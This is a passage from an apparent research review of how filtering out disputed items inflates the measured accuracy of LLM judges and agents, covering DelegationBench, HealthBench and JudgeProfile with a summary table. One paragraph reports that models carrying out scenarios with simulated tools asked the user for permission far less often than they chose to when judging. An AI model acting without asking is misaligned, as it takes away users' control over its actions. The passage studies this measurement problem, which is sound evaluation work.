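The models answered about as consistently on scenarios that divided people as on unanimous ones, which is evidence against the obvious explanation that the divisive scenarios are also harder for models. On average, a model gave the same answer in all five runs on 80.7% of the two-to-one scenarios and 78.2% of the unanimous ones. The models also agreed with each other equally often on both, about 79% of the time. But on the two-to-one scenarios, their answers matched the choice of most of the students less often.

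Sometimes this was because the models followed a stricter rule. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to look for conflicts in tomorrow's calendar and report back, and the agent proposes moving a meeting to 3 p.m. The majority label is "act", but all ten models chose not to act.

DelegationBench has 12 paired scenarios in which the user never asked for the proposed action. No model acted in more than about 22% of its runs on them, while the students cast 19 of their 36 votes for acting. "Act" was the majority label on eight of the 12, and given the vote total, at least five of those eight must have been two-to-one. A model that holds back on these loses points for disagreeing with two students about how much freedom an agent should have, even if it understood the case.

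Some of the labels also look wrong. Pochampally wrote 12 scenarios in which the agent can't proceed without a fact the user left out, such as which of two files with the same name to move. All ten models asked for the missing fact in every run. The students' majority vote was to ask in only eight of the 12 scenarios, with three labeled "act" and one unresolved. Every model therefore lost 2 points of full-pool accuracy on the three scenarios labeled "act" for giving the answer Pochampally had intended. If all three were two-to-one votes, correcting them would lower each model's inflation by 2 points.

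The number of possible responses matters too. The students often agreed that the agent shouldn't act but gave different reasons. Their pairwise agreement rates imply that they were unanimous on whether to act in 103 of the 156 scenarios, and on which of the four responses to pick in 79. A unanimity filter would remove 34% of the scenarios if it only required agreement on whether to act, and 49% if it required agreement on the exact response.

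Scoring the models against a randomly drawn student, with the seven unresolved scenarios included, raises the inflation to between 11.1 points (GPT-OSS-120B) and 16.4 points (Sol).

### Comparing the models with the students

Each student agreed with the other two on 73.8% to 79.8% of the scenarios where those two agreed with each other. Flash-Lite's slightly lower 73.4% is not directly comparable because it comes from a different mix of scenarios. The student comparison counts a unanimous scenario three times, once for each student left out, but counts a two-to-one scenario only once, when the dissenter is left out.

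With the same weights, Flash-Lite matches the two agreeing students 78.6% of the time, Gemini 3.6 Flash 77.3%, and the average student 77.2%. The other eight models score lower than the average student. The best models therefore look slightly worse than people only because the human baseline contains more of the clear scenarios.

DelegationBench is indirect evidence about evaluators. The models assess a proposed action, much as a permission checker would, but the benchmark tests decisions about when to act rather than judgments of others' work. Its scenarios are short and invented. The labels come from three technically trained students, and Pochampally treats them as a reference point, not as the truth.

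A high score on the benchmark also needn't reflect good judgment. After seeing the benchmark, Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looks for risky words and phrases about missing information. The rule matched the majority on 69.1% of scenarios, a higher share than eight of the ten models, but its decision changed in only nine of the 48 pairs.

Even a score corrected for the filter wouldn't predict how the models behave in use. When the models had to carry out 48 of the scenarios with simulated tools, all ten stopped to ask the user less often than they had chosen "ask for permission" when judging. For Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

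### Graders of medical answers

HealthBench, the set of medical conversations that physicians labelled, is closer to the usual work of an LLM judge. Han and Kim tested a panel of five recent judges (Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) on about 800 of its items. They scored the panel's majority verdict against the physicians' verdicts using macro F1, which weights performance on "criterion met" and "criterion not met" equally. The panel scored 0.619 with the official HealthBench grading prompt and 0.689 after a language model rewrote the criteria.

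Both scores exclude ties among the physicians and pool all other items, whatever the size of the majority, so they can't be used to measure how much the panel's performance falls as physicians disagree more. Changing the prompt moved the score by 7 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as a unanimity filter moves accuracy on MNLI and QAGS, although macro F1 and accuracy aren't strictly comparable.

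### Filters based on agreement between judges

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied why LLM judges prefer different responses. They collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public sources. For each pair, 21 judges chose the better response and compared the two on 87 attributes, such as clarity, humour and level of detail.

To check whether difficulty affected their results, the researchers grouped the items by whether two judges matched the reference label, the preference recorded in the original data set. The table covers every pairing of 19 judges and excludes two small models that often chose whichever response came second. The shares are calculated from the published counts.

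| Overall choices of the two judges | Share of cases | Agreement on attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Both match the reference label | 57.2% | 92.2% |
| Both contradict it | 18.5% | 90.9% |
| They choose different responses | 24.3% | 85.9% |

The table can't show what a human consensus filter would do, because its groups depend on the judges' answers rather than on how many annotators chose the reference label. Its last column also measures how often judges agree with each other about attributes, not how often they are right.

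Suppose a builder keeps only the items on which two judges choose the same response, then tests the same judges on those items. Based on the shares, the filter keeps 75.7% of cases and raises the judges' average accuracy from 69.3% to 75.5%, an inflation of 6.2 points. The judges average 50% on the removed items whatever their ability, because exactly one of them matches the label when they disagree.

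Both judges are wrong on almost a quarter of the items this filter keeps. Judges that agree more with each other also don't necessarily agree more with people. Han and Kim had a language model clarify the parts of a rubric that judges disagreed about most. On a set of news summaries, the judges' agreement with each other rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, but their agreement with expert ratings didn't detectably change.

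The main finding in *JudgeProfile* depends on a filter too. Cao and colleagues report that judges who prefer different responses still agree on 85.9% of attribute comparisons. They count a comparison only if each judge's answer stayed the same when the two responses swapped places, and only 22% of comparisons passed. When they used only each judge's first answer, 48% of comparisons counted and agreement was 69.5%. The stricter rule raised agreement by 16.4 percentage points. They publish both figures and limit their claim to comparisons that both judges can make reliably.

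Before measuring accuracy, they also removed the 3,092 pairs (6.2%) whose reference label was a tie. The best judge, Kimi-K3, scored 72.7% on a test sample of the rest. Even if it had got every tie wrong, including them would have lowered its score by only about 4.5 points.

The accuracy of the 21 judges varied far more between data sets. They averaged 87.5% on RewardBench, whose labels come from its builders, but only 60.4% on votes from a public chatbot arena. This 27-point difference shows how poorly a score on a curated test can predict agreement with ordinary users, but it doesn't measure inflation from a filter, because the two sets contain different items and the arena votes are probably noisier.

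### The results side by side

The table puts these results beside those from earlier sections, newest first. "Calc." marks accuracies and shares that are calculated from other published figures.

| Study and evaluator | Votes per item | Items kept | Retained share | Kept accuracy | Full-pool accuracy | Inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pochampally, ten models on DelegationBench | 3 | Unanimous | 53% | 60.8% to 83.5% | 50.6% to 73.4% | 8.7 to 14.6 |
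| Cao and colleagues, pairs of LLM judges | 2, by the judges themselves | Judges agree | 76% (calc.) | 75.5% (calc.) | 69.3% (calc.) | 6.2 |
| UPHELD, best LLM judge | 5 | Unanimous | About 25% | 93% | 80% to 83% (calc.) | 10 to 13 |
| CompOrca, LongCat-2.0 | 5, by the model itself | Unanimous | 96% | 97.2% | 95.7% | 1.5 |
| Elangovan and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet on MNLI | 5 | Unanimous | 58% | 89% | 82% | 7 |
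| Elangovan and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet on SNLI | 5 | Unanimous | 55% | 80% | 76% | 4 |
| Elangovan and colleagues, Llama 3 70B on QAGS | 3 | Unanimous | 66% | 94% | 87% | 7 |
| Elangovan and colleagues, Llama 3 70B on DICES | 100 to 150 | At least 80% agreement | 23% | 34% | 39% | −5 |
| Elangovan and colleagues, GPT-4 on MT-Bench | 3 or more | Unanimous | 46% (calc.) | 78% | 72% (calc.) | 7 |
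| Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, GPT-4 on MT-Bench | Single votes | No ties | 64% (calc.) | 85% | 66% | 19, with fewer answer options |
| Einhauser and colleagues, sensitivity of four antibody tests | None (laboratory reference) | No borderline samples | 72% (calc.) | 95.9% to 100% | 85.3% to 97.2% | 2 to 11 |
| Gordon and colleagues, toxicity model | 4 to 10 | All | 100% | 0.973 (ROC AUC, majority labels) | 0.726 (ROC AUC, individual labels) | Only the scoring changed |

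Where the filter used human votes and the answer options stayed the same, inflation was between 4 and 15 points in every case except DICES. The share of items removed explains much of this variation. CompOrca's accuracy gap of about 37 points is more than twice UPHELD's, but its inflation is far smaller because its filter removes only 4% of the items, while UPHELD's removes three quarters.

The same inflation can also matter more for an accurate evaluator. On QAGS, filtering lowered the apparent error rate by 7 points, from 13% to 6%, so someone relying on the filtered score would expect fewer than half the mistakes the judge makes. On MNLI, it also lowered the rate by 7 points, but from 18% to 11%. A builder should therefore report the error rates as well as the difference in points.

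These studies can't isolate the effect of the number of annotators because their tasks differ too much. A unanimity filter should remove more items when each has five votes than when each has three, but it would remove 47% of DelegationBench's 149 scenarios, which have three votes each, and only 42% of MNLI's pairs, which have five. Drawing three votes at random from each MNLI item and repeating the analysis would give a fairer comparison.

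The type of task also doesn't predict the size of the effect very well. MNLI and SNLI require the same judgment about pairs of sentences, and Claude 3 Sonnet judged both, but the inflation was 7 points on MNLI and 4 on SNLI. The filter removed slightly more of SNLI, so the difference comes from the accuracy gap, which was about 18 points on MNLI and 9 on SNLI.

DICES is the only row with negative inflation, and its judge scored barely above chance on every group of conversations. Filters that select for difficulty can make inflation much more negative, as when Pan and colleagues removed questions that were too easy for four judge models. Inflation is small when a filter removes only the few items without a majority, such as DelegationBench's seven unresolved scenarios.

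None of the unanimity results in the table is for a reward model. The closest figure is the 8.3-point gain from dropping ties in *Omni-Reward*.

### Whether filtering changes the ranking

Filtering barely changed the order of the ten models on DelegationBench. The top three and bottom two were the same whether the models were ranked on all 149 scenarios or only the 79 unanimous ones, and the rank correlation was 0.96. GPT-5.6 Sol moved the most, rising from eighth place to sixth.

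The correlation is this high partly because the unanimous scenarios make up more than half of the full set. The correlation between the unanimous and two-to-one scenarios, which don't overlap, is 0.84. Flash-Lite comes first on both, but it leads Gemini 3.6 Flash by only 1.2 points on the unanimous scenarios and 1.7 on the two-to-one scenarios. With this few scenarios, either model could be better.

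The choice of annotator mattered at least as much as the filter. Sonnet 5 matched one student on 52.7% of scenarios and another on 77.9%, a difference of about 25 points, far more than the filter inflated its score. Between pairs of students, the rank correlation of the models' scores ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, and Flash-Lite came first whichever student supplied the labels.

In the antibody study, only the two nearly equal Roche tests swapped places, and GPT-4 stayed ahead of Claude in Chatbot Arena when ties were left out. None of these studies shows filtering putting a clearly worse evaluator first. A filtered set may therefore be adequate for choosing the best of several evaluators, provided the leader is well ahead, but it can greatly understate how often the chosen evaluator will be wrong.

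### How publication may skew the figures

The table can include only studies that kept their disputed items, and many builders discard them. The memory study and *PADMÉ*, for example, are missing because neither published accuracies for the pairs it left out. If builders who filter heavily are less likely to publish such accuracies, the table understates the inflation in typical filtered sets.

Published results may also be biased in the other direction, toward overstating the inflation, because researchers who split accuracy by agreement usually expect a difference and may not report it when they find none. Some results are less open to this suspicion. Pochampally gives the split in an appendix and keeps the score on all 149 scenarios as the main result. Einhauser and colleagues chose their borderline range in advance, and Elangovan and colleagues published the reversal on DICES even though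 they couldn't explain it.

The table's 12 rows are also not all independent. Five come from Elangovan and colleagues, who tested models from 2023 and 2024, so an average over the rows would depend heavily on which data sets that team chose.
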